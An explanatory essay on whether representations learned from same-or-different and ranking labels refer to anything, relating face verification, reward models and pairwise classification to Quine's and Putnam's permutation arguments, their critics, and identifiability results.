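# What learned representations refer to when the training labels only compare examples

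## What the labels say and what the question is

Some machine learning models learn from labels that name things. A model trained on photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", for example, learns to name the animal in new photographs. Other models learn from labels that only compare examples. Such a label might record that two photographs show the same person, without naming the person, or that one answer to a question is better than another, without scoring either. Face-matching software can learn this way, and so do reward models, which give each answer a score and help developers train chatbots.

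The question is whether the internal states of such a model refer to anything in particular. For example, if a face-matching network has learned to tell photographs of two women apart, does one of its internal states stand for one of the women, even though no label named her? Philosophers have long asked a similar question about words. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that even complete evidence about how people use words leaves open what the words refer to. The answer matters for models because researchers give internal states names such as "deception" or "quality", and engineers act on those names. If training on comparisons does not settle what a state refers to, the name needs other evidence to support it.

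### Encoders, losses and the two kinds of label

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers. When the model works by comparing these vectors, usually by distance, researchers call them embeddings. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels, and training changes the model in small steps to lower it.

Two face-processing tasks show how comparison labels differ from class labels. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) distinguishes face recognition, which assigns a photograph to one of a fixed number of classes, one per person, from face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. If y₁ and y₂ are the people in the two photographs, the correct output for verification is 1 when y₁ = y₂ and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three photographs, two of Ana and one of Ben. The class labels are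 Ana, Ana and Ben. The three possible pairs have one "same" label and two "different" labels. Swapping the names Ana and Ben changes every class label but none of the same-or-different labels.

*FaceNet* (2015), a well-known example, maps each photograph to a vector so that pictures of the same person lie close together, whatever the lighting or pose, and pictures of different people lie far apart. The networks in *How Far is Too Far?* (2026) work the same way. Each takes an image of 128 by 128 pixels and returns 960 numbers, scaled so that every image becomes a point on a sphere of radius one. Training uses three images at a time: an anchor, a match and a non-match. The loss falls as the anchor moves closer to the match relative to the non-match. The networks never output a name. After training, the researchers choose a distance threshold and count any pair closer than the threshold as the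 same.

Ranking labels, by contrast, only compare examples. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a large language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Each training item contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person preferred, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The model's developers treat the score as a stand-in for the "quality" of a response, but the label records only which of the two responses the person preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the case of a rater who compares two answers to a medical prompt. Her choice does not determine how much she valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers she would have picked. It does not supply a scale either, because scores of 7 and 5 put the two answers in the same order as scores of 107 and 105.

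*Learning from Aggregate Observations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) puts both kinds of label into one framework. Each example has features X, which the model receives, and an unobserved true target Z. The label Y depends on the targets of two or more examples. For same-or-different labels, Z is a class and Y records whether Z₁ = Z₂. For ranking labels, Z is a number and Y records whether Z₁ > Z₂. Many different assignments of targets produce the same labels, so a learner cannot identify the true assignment from the labels alone.

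This framework assumes there is a true target. That is a safe assumption for faces, since each photograph shows a particular person, but less safe for answers. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of choices between answers, assumes that a hidden reward lies behind them, but *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading this as a claim that human values really are single numbers. So for a reward model, it is unclear from the start whether there is a single thing for the score to refer to.

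### What the inputs add

The model gets evidence from the examples themselves as well as from the comparisons between them. A face network receives pixels, and a reward model receives the text of the prompt and the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the model must also predict the target of a single new example from its features.

For comparison, suppose a music recommender gives each song an arbitrary number and learns one vector per number from records of which of two songs a listener chose. The number 4,817 carries no information about tempo or language. Swapping 4,817 and 212 everywhere in the records and repeating the same training would give the same vectors, with those two swapped. So everything the model learns about a song comes from the song's place in the comparisons.

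When a network takes in pixels, its vector for a new photograph of Ana depends on how she looks in that photograph, and renaming people does not change which pixels produce which vector. The pixels do not name her, but they link the vector to her face without going through the labels, which a bare identifier does not do. This is an inference from how the two systems work, and Zhang and colleagues do not prove it. How much this link matters depends on what one thinks reference requires.

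Practical models also learn from other evidence. The networks in *How Far is Too Far?* start from the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in named categories. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* starts from a language model trained on a great deal of human text. *Towards Fair Face Verification* notes that verification systems often take their embeddings from a face-recognition model, in which case the embeddings were learned from class labels. Models that learn only from comparisons are therefore rarer than the loss function used in the last stage of training would suggest, and an argument about pure comparison labels applies to these systems only after allowing for their earlier training.

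### Reference, vehicle and conceptual role

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between representational tokens and objects or properties. For example, the name "Barack Obama" refers to a particular man. Names are the standard example, but concepts, mental maps and pictures can refer too. Philosophers dispute what makes a token refer to one thing and not another. On some theories, it is a description in the speaker's mind that fits only one object. On others, it is a causal chain that runs back to an occasion when somebody named the object.

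The vehicle is the thing that refers. For a written name, it is the ink. Inside a network, it may be a single unit or a direction, which is a combination of activity across many units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers who study the insides of networks use the word "feature" both for vehicles, such as neurons and directions, and for what they represent, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. "The model contains a dog feature" can therefore mean only that a unit tends to become active for pictures of dogs or, more strongly, that the unit represents dogs.

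Conceptual role is the part of an item's meaning that comes from its relations to other items. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses the word "brother" as an example. Grasping the word means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". On the strongest version of conceptual role semantics, an item's meaning consists entirely of its role.

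One of Putnam's thought experiments challenges that version. It describes a distant planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there use the word "water" with the same thoughts and inferences as people on Earth, yet their word arguably refers to XYZ. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) explains that some defenders of conceptual role responded by dividing meaning into two factors, a role inside the head and a reference that depends on the outside world. Others kept a single factor but extended the role through perception and action to include things in the world. Block adds that the two-factor approach does not restrict which roles can go with which truth conditions.

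A comparison label seems to contribute to role because it relates examples to one another, though only loosely, since the distance between two vectors is not an inference. But the similarities and rankings do give each item a place among the others, so they raise the same philosophical problem of whether a place in a pattern can settle which thing in the world occupies it. A network with a camera also has something like the longer kind of role, at least for perception, but whether that is enough is a separate question.

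### Three questions about one unit

Three questions about a trained model are easy to confuse. Which unit or direction corresponds to a category? Which things in the world activate that unit or direction? What does it represent?

Suppose a researcher uses a probe, a small model that learns to read a property off the activations of a larger one, to find a unit that becomes active for photographs of dogs. She then shows the network many photographs, records the unit's activity, and finds that it also becomes active for some coyotes. The unit might represent dogs, in which case its response to coyotes is an error, or it might represent dogs-or-coyotes, in which case the response is correct. Her measurements fit both readings, so they don't settle what the unit represents. Block describes the same difficulty for words, since people who use the word "dog" competently also mistake coyotes for dogs,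 and a theory of meaning has to distinguish those errors from correct uses.

The difficulty is that carrying information about something differs from representing it. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, smoke can carry the information that there is a fire only if there really is one, whereas a representation can be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects the idea of carrying information with probes, which test whether activations carry information about some property. A successful probe therefore does not yet show that a network represents the property.

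Researchers disagree about what else representation requires. The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can also misrepresent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar information and use conditions but drops misrepresentation, arguing that it is not needed to diagnose whether something is a representation at all. That may be right about diagnosis, but it seems hard to decide what a unit represents without a standard of error, because only such a standard separates "dog" from "dog-or-coyote".

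How hard each of the three questions is also depends on the model. In a reward model, the score is the vehicle by design. Testers can find out what it responds to by checking, for example, whether it rises when an answer gets longer. It is much harder to say whether it represents quality, the raters' preferences, or something that happened to go along with both. In a face network, even the vehicle is hard to find, because no single unit need correspond to Ana, and the best candidate may be a region of the sphere where her photographs land.

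### Identifiable up to a transformation

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would fix its value. It is identifiable up to a transformation if unlimited data would fix everything about it except a stated kind of change. For example, the distances between towns identify a map of them up to rotation, reflection and a shift of the whole map. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, same-or-different labels can identify a classifier at best up to a reordering of its classes, and ranking labels can identify a score up to an added constant, under certain assumptions about noise.

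*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of representations that earlier work had often treated as one. Statistical identifiability concerns consistency between training runs. Let f and f′ be encoders from any two runs that both reach the lowest possible loss. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a family of transformations, such as rotations, if some member h of the family makes f(x) equal to h(f′(x)), exactly or within a small tolerance, for practically every input x. Structural identifiability is stronger because it requires the encoder to match some hidden quantity u that produced the data, again up to a transformation in the family. *Position* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction under the names "relative" and "absolute" identifiability.

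The choice of family affects the measured mismatch. Nelson and colleagues compared two small language models that had the same design and training data but came from separate runs. The average mismatch was 0.219 of the width of the space when they aligned the models only by reordering coordinates, 0.150 when they allowed rotations and a change of scale, and 0.131 when they allowed any linear map. These models learned to predict text, not to compare examples, but the same method can measure the mismatch between models trained on comparisons.

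Even in the best case, structural identifiability leaves the order and sign of the factors undetermined. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives an example in which three hidden factors Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ produce the data, and an encoder's three outputs are 2Z₃, −Z₁ and 0.5Z₂. The encoder has recovered every factor without mixing any of them, so by the usual standards it deserves a perfect score. But the position of the first output doesn't indicate that it corresponds to the third factor, and nothing indicates that the second output has a reversed sign. Nelson and colleagues regard order and sign as generally impossible to resolve, since there is no good reason for a model to encode an object's position from left to right rather than right to left.

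Identifiability is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Two people with differently wired brains can think about the same planet, so representations don't have to match to refer to the same thing. Every training run could also produce exactly the same vector while its referent remained in dispute. In the example of the three factors, a researcher who can measure the factors can tell which output goes with which factor, because she has access to the factors as well as to the pattern among the outputs. The arguments of Quine and Putnam concern what basis there would be for matching them if only the pattern were available.

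## Permutation arguments about reference

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) made his case with an imaginary linguist who has to translate a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist's evidence is what Quine called stimulus meaning, which is roughly which sensory stimulations would lead a speaker to agree with a sentence and which would lead them to reject it. If speakers agree to "Gavagai" whenever an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit", the two one-word sentences match.

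That match leaves open what "gavagai" applies to. It could apply to whole rabbits, rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or attached parts of rabbits. It could even name a single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it and a part of it. This case is harder than that of the unit that could represent either dogs or dogs-or-coyotes, because photographs of coyotes can at least distinguish those two readings. A rabbit is present whenever a rabbit stage is, so no scene could favor "rabbit" over "rabbit stage" or the reverse.

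Quine concluded that reference is inscrutable, meaning that there is no fact of the matter about what the terms apply to (Calvo Garzon, 1999, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*). A longer investigation by the linguist would therefore not settle the question. The claim concerns terms, not whole sentences. Quine allowed that "A rabbit is there" can be a good translation of "Gavagai" even if nothing in the native language corresponds to the word "rabbit".

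### Proxy functions

Quine later gave a more general argument, which doesn't need the alternative referents to be in the same place, as rabbits and rabbit stages are. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's definition of a proxy function as an explicit one-to-one transformation f of the objects that a language is about. The translator reinterprets each predicate so that it is true of f(x) wherever it was true of x, and each name that referred to x so that it refers to f(x). The sentences stay the same, and people go on accepting them in the same situations.

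Reynolds borrows an example in which the permutation f maps London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon, and the Moon to London. Suppose these are the only objects. The language has a name for each object, the predicate "is foggy", and the relation "is older than". Only London is foggy. The Moon is older than Everest, which is older than London.

| Expression | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
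|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | true of London | true of Everest |
| "is older than" | orders them Moon, Everest, London | orders them London, Moon, Everest |

On the permuted interpretation, "London is foggy" is still true because "London" refers to Everest and "is foggy" is true of Everest. "The Moon is older than London" is still true because it is now about London and Everest, and London comes before Everest in the new order. "London is older than Everest" is still false because it is now about Everest and the Moon, and Everest comes last. "Nothing is older than the Moon" is still true because it is now about London, and nothing comes before London.

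The same holds for every other sentence in the language. The reinterpreted relation holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when the original relation R holds between a and b, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. Sentences with "something" and "everything" also keep theirs, because f reaches every object exactly once. If an object meets the original condition, its image under f meets the reinterpreted one.

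Reynolds thinks Quine's version of the argument fails. Quine treated evidence for reference as evidence for translation, so the permuted scheme ought to translate sentences as well as the standard one does. But it translates "London is foggy" as "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy", where the f-inverse of an object is whatever f maps to that object. If f maps London to Everest, someone who came to believe that Everest had never existed would still accept "London is foggy" but would stop accepting the translation. The translator could prevent this by stipulating that f moves London only if Everest exists. Even then, the translation would support inferences that the original does not, for example that something is f(London).

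Reynolds grants that these mismatches do not show that the permuted scheme is wrong, only that Quine has not established that the evidence supports both schemes equally. The objection also depends on which sentences a speaker would accept, so it doesn't carry over easily to an encoder, which outputs vectors rather than judgments about sentences.

### Putnam's theorem and its target

Philosophers usually credit Putnam with the permutation argument, although Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, notes that John Wallace had developed one in the 1970s and that Hartry Field and Donald Davidson had discussed it. Putnam extended the result from truth values to truth conditions by choosing a permutation for each possible world, so that every sentence remains true in exactly the same worlds as before. In his best-known example, he reinterprets "cat" as "cat*" and "mat" as "mat*", where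 cats* are cherries and mats* are trees in the actual world. "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat* is on a mat*" still have the same truth value in every possible world. Fixing the truth conditions of whole sentences therefore does not fix what their words refer to.

Putnam meant the result as a reductio of metaphysical realism, as PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains, and did not believe that anyone refers to cherries with the word "cat". Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, describes metaphysical realism as the view that the world is independent of any particular representation of it, and that people might be unable to represent it correctly at all. Such a realist needs words to have a determinate relation to things. Putnam argued that even an ideal theory, one that meets every test that observation and scientific method could impose, would be true under many different assignments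 of referents.

Sud contrasts Putnam's argument with one that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Kripke's argument depends on gaps in the evidence. Nobody has ever added certain enormous numbers, so everything people have done with the plus sign also fits "quadding", a function that agrees with addition for moderate numbers and gives 5 for extremely large ones. A permuted interpretation, by contrast, agrees with the intended one on every sentence in the language, including sentences that nobody will ever use. Similarly, for a model trained on comparisons, new labels could rule out some rival hypotheses about the next pair of examples, but even unlimited labels would not rule out the permuted interpretations.

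### Newman's objection

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had raised a related problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts but not what the parts or relations are. Newman replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

The claim that three unknown objects stand in some relation that ranks them is true of any three objects, because we can put them in any order, and the list of which comes before which is a relation that ranks them. The same method works for any pattern among n items, because we can pair any n objects one to one with the items and copy the pattern across. If every list of pairs counts as a relation, then the claim that some things in the world have this pattern implies only that there are at least n things.

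Putnam argued that too many interpretations make a theory true, whereas Newman objected that the existence of such an interpretation is nearly trivial. Suppose a researcher finds that the distances among a network's vectors form an intricate pattern and infers that something in the world has the same pattern. She has learned very little unless she can also say which relation in the world she means, such as resemblance between faces. Newman's objection doesn't apply if she measures how alike the faces are and compares those measurements with the distances, because she has chosen the relation before comparing.

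### What permutations do to comparison labels

An automorphism is a rearrangement of a structure's items that preserves all the relations among them. The two kinds of comparison label differ sharply in how many automorphisms they allow. For same-or-different labels, the relation among the classes is equality, which doesn't distinguish one class from another. Any one-to-one map f of the classes onto themselves preserves equality, since f(x) = f(y) exactly when x = y. A set of n classes therefore has n! automorphisms, or 3,628,800 for ten classes.

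This count applies to the classes, and the photographs themselves may have more structure. In the earlier example, with two photographs of Ana and one of Ben, no one-to-one map of the photographs that preserves "same person" can swap the two people, because a group of two cannot map onto a group of one. A researcher who already knew how many photographs each person had supplied could use the group sizes to tell which group was whose. But this method depends on how someone assembled the collection, and it would fail for two people with the same number of photographs.

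A finite strict ranking has only one automorphism, the identity, which leaves everything where it is. An automorphism must map the top item to an item with nothing above it, and the top item is the only one. The same reasoning applies to the second item, and so on down the list. This assumes the ranking is complete. If raters prefer A to B and C to D but never compare items across the two pairs, exchanging A with C and B with D preserves every recorded preference.

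Putnam's argument applies even to a complete ranking, where each item has a position that no other item has. An automorphism moves the items but keeps the relation fixed, while Putnam's argument changes the relation too. In the three-object example, the order by age has only the identity as an automorphism, so f does not preserve it. The permuted interpretation still works because "is older than" no longer refers to the order by age. For ten ranked answers, each of the 3,628,800 permutations gives an interpretation on which every label is true, provided that "is better than" changes its meaning to match.

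Permuting the classes does not require any change to the meaning of "same", because a one-to-one map takes equality to equality, but permuting ranked items requires a new meaning for "better" unless the permutation is the identity. So anyone who could fix the meaning of "better" independently would block every permutation of a complete ranking except the identity, whereas fixing the meaning of "same" would not block any permutation of the classes. Quine and Putnam wrote about languages rather than training labels, and this comparison of the two kinds of label is an inference from their constructions.

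### Whether "same" separates rabbits from rabbit stages

Quine agreed that his linguist could distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages by pointing and asking questions about sameness, such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" or "Do we have here one gavagai or two?". But he objected that the linguist would first have to know which native expressions to use to ask those questions.

Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit, waits a minute, points to the same rabbit again and asks what seems to be "Is this the same gavagai?". The speaker agrees. If the native phrase means "is the same as", then gavagais cannot be momentary stages, because the linguist pointed to a different stage each time. But if the phrase means "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker's answer is correct even if gavagais are stages. The linguist can keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of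 "same". Quine thought that the translations of identity terms, plurals, articles and pronouns all depend on one another in this way, so none of them can serve as an independent check on the others.

Quine also anticipated the objection that even a speechless animal can judge whether two things are the same. He accepted this for resemblance, since an animal's trained responses provide plenty of evidence about which stimulations it treats as alike. But the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages depends on numerical identity (being one and the same thing), which resemblance doesn't settle.

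Face verification has a similar gap. The label on a pair of photographs could mean that they show the same person or that they show stages of the same person, and every pair gets the same label either way. A trained network is in some ways closer to Quine's animal than to his speaker, because its output depends only on how close two vectors are. Closeness differs from numerical identity because it isn't transitive. The vectors for photographs A and C can each be close enough to B's to match but too far apart to match each other, whereas if A and B show the same person and so do B and C, then A and C must too.

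### Changing the model and changing the interpretation

Permutations come up in two separate ways in the study of trained models. The first is as a symmetry of the loss. Suppose a network has two output units and counts two photographs as the same when the same unit is more active for both. After training, unit 1 responds to Ana and unit 2 to Ben. If an engineer swaps all the weights that feed the two units, unit 1 will respond to Ben and unit 2 to Ana. The loss stays the same because it depends only on whether two photographs activate the same unit. But the swap produces a different model, and the engineer can detect the difference by showing the network a photograph of Ana and recording unit 1.

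A reinterpretation changes the claim about what unit 1 refers to, along with enough other claims to keep everything consistent. Every weight and activation in the network stays the same, so unit 1 still responds to photographs of Ana, and no measurement of the network's activity can detect the reinterpretation.

Reference can be determinate even when the loss has a symmetry. The English word "gift" means a present and the German word "Gift" means poison. The meanings could have been the other way round, but each word's meaning is still clear. Similarly, if a unit refers to whatever regularly causes it to respond, then unit 1 determinately refers to Ana in the first network and to Ben in the second.

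Reinterpretation doesn't require a symmetry either. Suppose the engineer trains the network on class labels, so that unit 1 has to be active whenever the label is "Ana". Exchanging the units would now raise the loss, so the symmetry is gone. Putnam could still permute what the unit refers to, as long as he permuted what the label "Ana" refers to in the same way. Theorems about label swapping describe which models reach the lowest loss, so they concern symmetries. Proving that only one model reaches it, or that many do, would neither refute nor support Putnam's argument.

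### Causal theories and "just more theory"

The most common reply to Putnam is that causation picks out the right interpretation. On this view, "cat" refers to cats because cats, unlike cherries, stand in the appropriate causal relation to people's use of the word. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, causality had seemed to anchor language in reality before Putnam developed his criticism. Putnam's response, known as "just more theory", is that a causal theory of reference only adds more sentences to the ideal theory, and that a permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with every other word.

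Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, holds that Putnam's response to the causal theory misses the point, because the causal theorist claims that causation itself fixes reference and does not rely on the word "causation" to do it. David Lewis and others made the same objection. Putnam accused his critics of begging the question, and Ernest Sosa called the debate an impasse. Devitt seems right on this narrow point, because a causal relation could connect a word to cats even if nobody had a word for the relation. Reynolds, in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, defends Putnam by noting that he later aimed the argument at indirect realism about perception. Reynolds argues that Putnam's responses to the causal theory make better sense against that target.

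Devitt nevertheless came to think that the causal reply is incomplete. The word "cat" also has causal relations to dogs, so one could use those to define another relation, reference*, that links "cat" to dogs. The causal theorist has to explain why reference matters and reference* does not. Devitt answers that reference helps explain thoughts and actions. If a woman sees the cat Nana, thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her, the fact that her thought is about Nana helps explain both why she had it and what she did next. The fact that some other relation connects the thought to a dog called Fido explains neither. In a face network, reference can similarly help explain why the vectors arise, since photographs of Ana cause them. It explains much less about what happens next, because the network does little with the vectors beyond comparing them.

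Putnam also objected that a cat's being on a mat and a cat*'s being on a mat* are the same event, so a word causally connected to one is connected in the same way to the other. Devitt replies that even if this were true of the events, it would not follow for the things involved, because actual cats* are cherries, and cherries have different effects from cats.

A second objection was that nothing in nature makes one factor "the" cause of anything. A person who blames a fire on a spark treats the oxygen in the room as a background condition, and on Putnam's view that choice reflects the person's interests. Devitt admits he has nothing interesting to say about the nature of causality that would answer this. But he points out that psychology, economics and history also give causal explanations, so the objection would count as much against their central concepts as against reference.

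The "qua-problem" is the difficulty that bears most directly on Quine. When people first called Nana by her name, they were in causal contact with her, but also with a spatial part of her and a temporal part of her. The cats that gave "cat" its use were also felines and mammals. Causal contact alone does not determine which of these the word refers to, and Devitt doubts that theories based on the history of a word can solve the problem alone. Causal theories are therefore good at ruling out permutations that send cats to cherries or London to Everest, but bad at ruling out reinterpretations in terms of rabbit stages. The same is true for the face network, because the causes of its vector for Ana include Ana, the side of her face nearest the camera and the stage of her life at which somebody took the photograph.

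### Natural properties

Lewis's reply relies instead on the properties themselves. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) retells a joke about a man who dismisses a counterexample to his theory by saying he meant his words in a way that allows no counterexamples. Something similar happens if the only constraint on interpretation is that the ideal theory should come out true, and an extra constraint would prevent it. Van Fraassen (1997), also in a paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, says Lewis's solution treats classes as real and divides them into arbitrary and natural ones.

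Sud calls the resulting theory "reference magnetism". It holds that the correct interpretation has the best combination of fit and eligibility. An interpretation fits to the extent that it matches how people are disposed to use sentences, and it is eligible to the extent that it assigns natural properties to basic words. Being green, for example, is more natural than being grue, which can be defined as being green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. An interpretation that puts the number 2 among the things called "dog" fits as well as the ordinary one but is less eligible. Sud adds that Wolfgang Schwarz has argued persuasively that Lewis never endorsed this theory and only suggested it to people who accept certain assumptions of Putnam's.

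Putnam could object that the word "natural" can itself be reinterpreted. The realist could answer, as with causation, that the properties constrain reference, not the word. Sud argues that even if this answer succeeds, natural predicates are not enough to fix reference. They leave the meaning of "something" radically indeterminate given a weak assumption about what a language can express, and they leave predicates indeterminate as well if the assumption is slightly stronger. Sud proposes treating some meanings of logical words as more natural than others, which is a larger commitment than many philosophers want to make.

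Naturalness helps more with training labels that rank examples than with labels that mark them as same or different. In the three-object example, the permuted meaning of "is older than" puts London before the Moon and the Moon before Everest. This order has nothing to do with age and looks arbitrary, so a preference for natural relations would rule against it. But the labels might fit more than one natural relation. The order by age, with the Moon first and London last, is also the order by distance from London. We cannot tell from a short ranking which of the two it records, and naturalness does not obviously favor either. With same-or-different labels, a permutation might replace Ana with Ben, who is no less natural a referent. The relation of sameness does not change, so it cannot become less natural.

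### Psychological simplicity

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright argued that simplicity can count as evidence for a theory of reference. Quine's deviant schemes are usually more complicated than the standard one, because the translator has to reinterpret "same" and other words to compensate for the strange reading of "gavagai". Calvo Garzon responded with a deviant scheme that he claimed is structurally as simple as the standard one. Such a scheme could still fail Wright's criterion of psychological simplicity, which concerns the speaker's mind as well as the theory.

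Calvo Garzon argues that this criterion makes sense only if people think in a language of thought, with inner symbols that combine like words in a sentence. We could then ask which theory of reference makes inner processing simpler. He contrasts this picture with the small recurrent networks that Jeff Elman trained in the 1990s to predict the next word in sentences such as "boy who boys chase chases boy". These networks represent each word as a pattern of activity across many units, with similar patterns for similar words. Calvo Garzon concludes that if human thought works like this, psychological simplicity favors neither the standard theory nor the deviant one. However, a network trained on simple sentences provides limited evidence about whether human thought does work this way.

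For trained networks, there is a more direct reason to doubt that simplicity will decide the matter. A reinterpretation leaves every unit and weight unchanged, so the network is equally simple under either interpretation. Descriptions of the referents do differ in simplicity, since "Ana" is shorter than "the mountain that f assigns to Ana". But this difference favors Ana as the referent only if there is some reason to think that reference follows what people find easy to describe.

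## What same-or-different labels teach a classifier

A network can learn to sort photographs into classes from same-or-different labels alone, about as accurately as one trained on class labels. Hsu, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships. Their deepest network misclassified 5.6% of new images after learning from pairs and 6.5% after learning from class labels. But the pair labels could not show which of the ten outputs corresponded to cats, so the researchers had to match outputs to classes afterward, using images with class labels.

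### From class probabilities to pair labels

Suppose a classifier has three outputs. It gives one photograph probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three classes and gives another 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability that both photographs belong to the first class is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For the second class it is 0.06, and for the third it is 0.01. The probability that they share a class is the total, 0.49. In general, if the classifier gives the two photographs probabilities p₁, …, p_C and q₁, …, q_C, then

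P(same) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_C q_C.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the class of one photograph carries no information about the class of the other. Zhang and colleagues note that this assumption can fail if people collect examples in batches, because examples in the same batch tend to be alike.

Suppose an engineer reorders the outputs, so that the first photograph gets 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the second gets 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.01, 0.42 and 0.06, which still add up to 0.49. The total stays the same for every pair of photographs and every reordering, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. With ten classes, all 3,628,800 orders therefore fit any set of pair labels equally well. This is a symmetry of the loss, since reordering changes the outputs themselves but leaves the loss the same.

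Hsu and colleagues' loss for a pair is −log P(same) if the label is "same" and −log(1 − P(same)) if it is "different". For a "same" pair, the loss reaches zero only if the classifier gives both photographs a probability of 1 for the same class. If it gave each photograph a probability of one third for each of three classes, P(same) would be only 1/3. Training therefore pushes the classifier to assign each photograph to a single class, even though no label specifies one. The step that multiplies and adds the class probabilities to compute P(same) has no weights of its own, so training changes only the classifier, and the researchers drop that step afterward.

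An earlier loss measured the difference between the two photographs' class probabilities, so it is zero when both photographs get one third for every class. With that loss, the deepest network misclassified 79.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. Hsu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck because the loss did not favor matching predictions that were confident over matching predictions that were uncertain.

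### Consistent at most up to a permutation

Zhang and colleagues proved that a classifier trained on pairs is consistent at most up to a permutation of the classes. A consistent estimate approaches the truth as the data grow without limit. Here, the estimate approaches a set of classifiers that all fit the labels equally well. The set contains the true classifier with its classes in every possible order. The qualifier "at most" is needed because the set can also contain other classifiers.

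Their counterexample uses triplet labels, which record whether example A is more similar to B than to C. If similarity only means belonging to the same class, the answer is "yes" exactly when A and B share a class and C belongs to another. Suppose there are three classes and the features are useless, so every example has the same class probabilities pᵢ of 1/3 − W, 1/3 and 1/3 + W. The probability of a "yes" is the sum of pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ) over the three classes, which is 2/9 for any W.

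If W is 0, the three classes are equally common. If W is 1/3, the first class is empty and the third is twice as common as the second. Reordering the classes can't turn one case into the other, yet even unlimited triplet labels would not be enough to tell them apart. Pair labels would be, because two random examples would share a class 1/3 of the time in the first case and 5/9 in the second.

Pair labels can also leave more than the order of the classes undetermined. If we treat each photograph's probabilities as coordinates of a point, P(same) depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them. Zhang and colleagues point out that rotating or reflecting all the points together about the origin therefore leaves P(same) unchanged. Most rotations would produce negative probabilities, which rules them out, but some remain possible.

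For example, with three classes, replacing every probability p with 2/3 − p is a rotation, and it gives valid probabilities as long as no original probability exceeds 2/3. Suppose the true class probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one photograph and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for another. The first class is the most likely for both, and P(same) is 0.37. The replacement changes the probabilities to about 0.17, 0.37 and 0.47 for one photograph and 0.17, 0.47 and 0.37 for the other. P(same) is still 0.37, but the most likely class is now the third for one photograph and the second for the other. If every photograph were this ambiguous, pair labels would not even determine which photographs the classifier should put in the same class.

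This problem disappears if the true classifier is certain about some photographs in each class. For each of these photographs, one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, so its point is at distance 1 from the origin, and every other valid point is closer. A rotation or reflection does not change a point's distance from the origin, so it must send each of these points to a point that also has one probability of 1, which means it can only reorder the classes. Zhang and colleagues do not give this argument or the example with 2/3, but they report that their method works well when the true labels are not too ambiguous.

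### Matching outputs to names

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three collections of small grayscale images, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains clothing, and Kuzushiji-MNIST contains characters from old Japanese books. The table shows the networks' average accuracy over ten runs, along with results for k-means, a standard method of grouping examples without labels.

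| Collection | No labels (k-means) | Triplet labels | Pair labels | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 52.30 | 94.94 | 98.84 | 99.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50.94 | 81.49 | 90.59 | 91.97 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 40.22 | 81.94 | 93.45 | 94.47 |

To score the networks trained on pairs and triplets, the researchers matched outputs to classes using a small number of images with class labels, choosing the matching that got the most of those images right. If they had matched outputs to digits at random, the expected score would have been 10%, however well the network had grouped the images. So the score of 98.84% measures how well the network separates the digits, and doesn't show that the pair labels taught it which digit is which.

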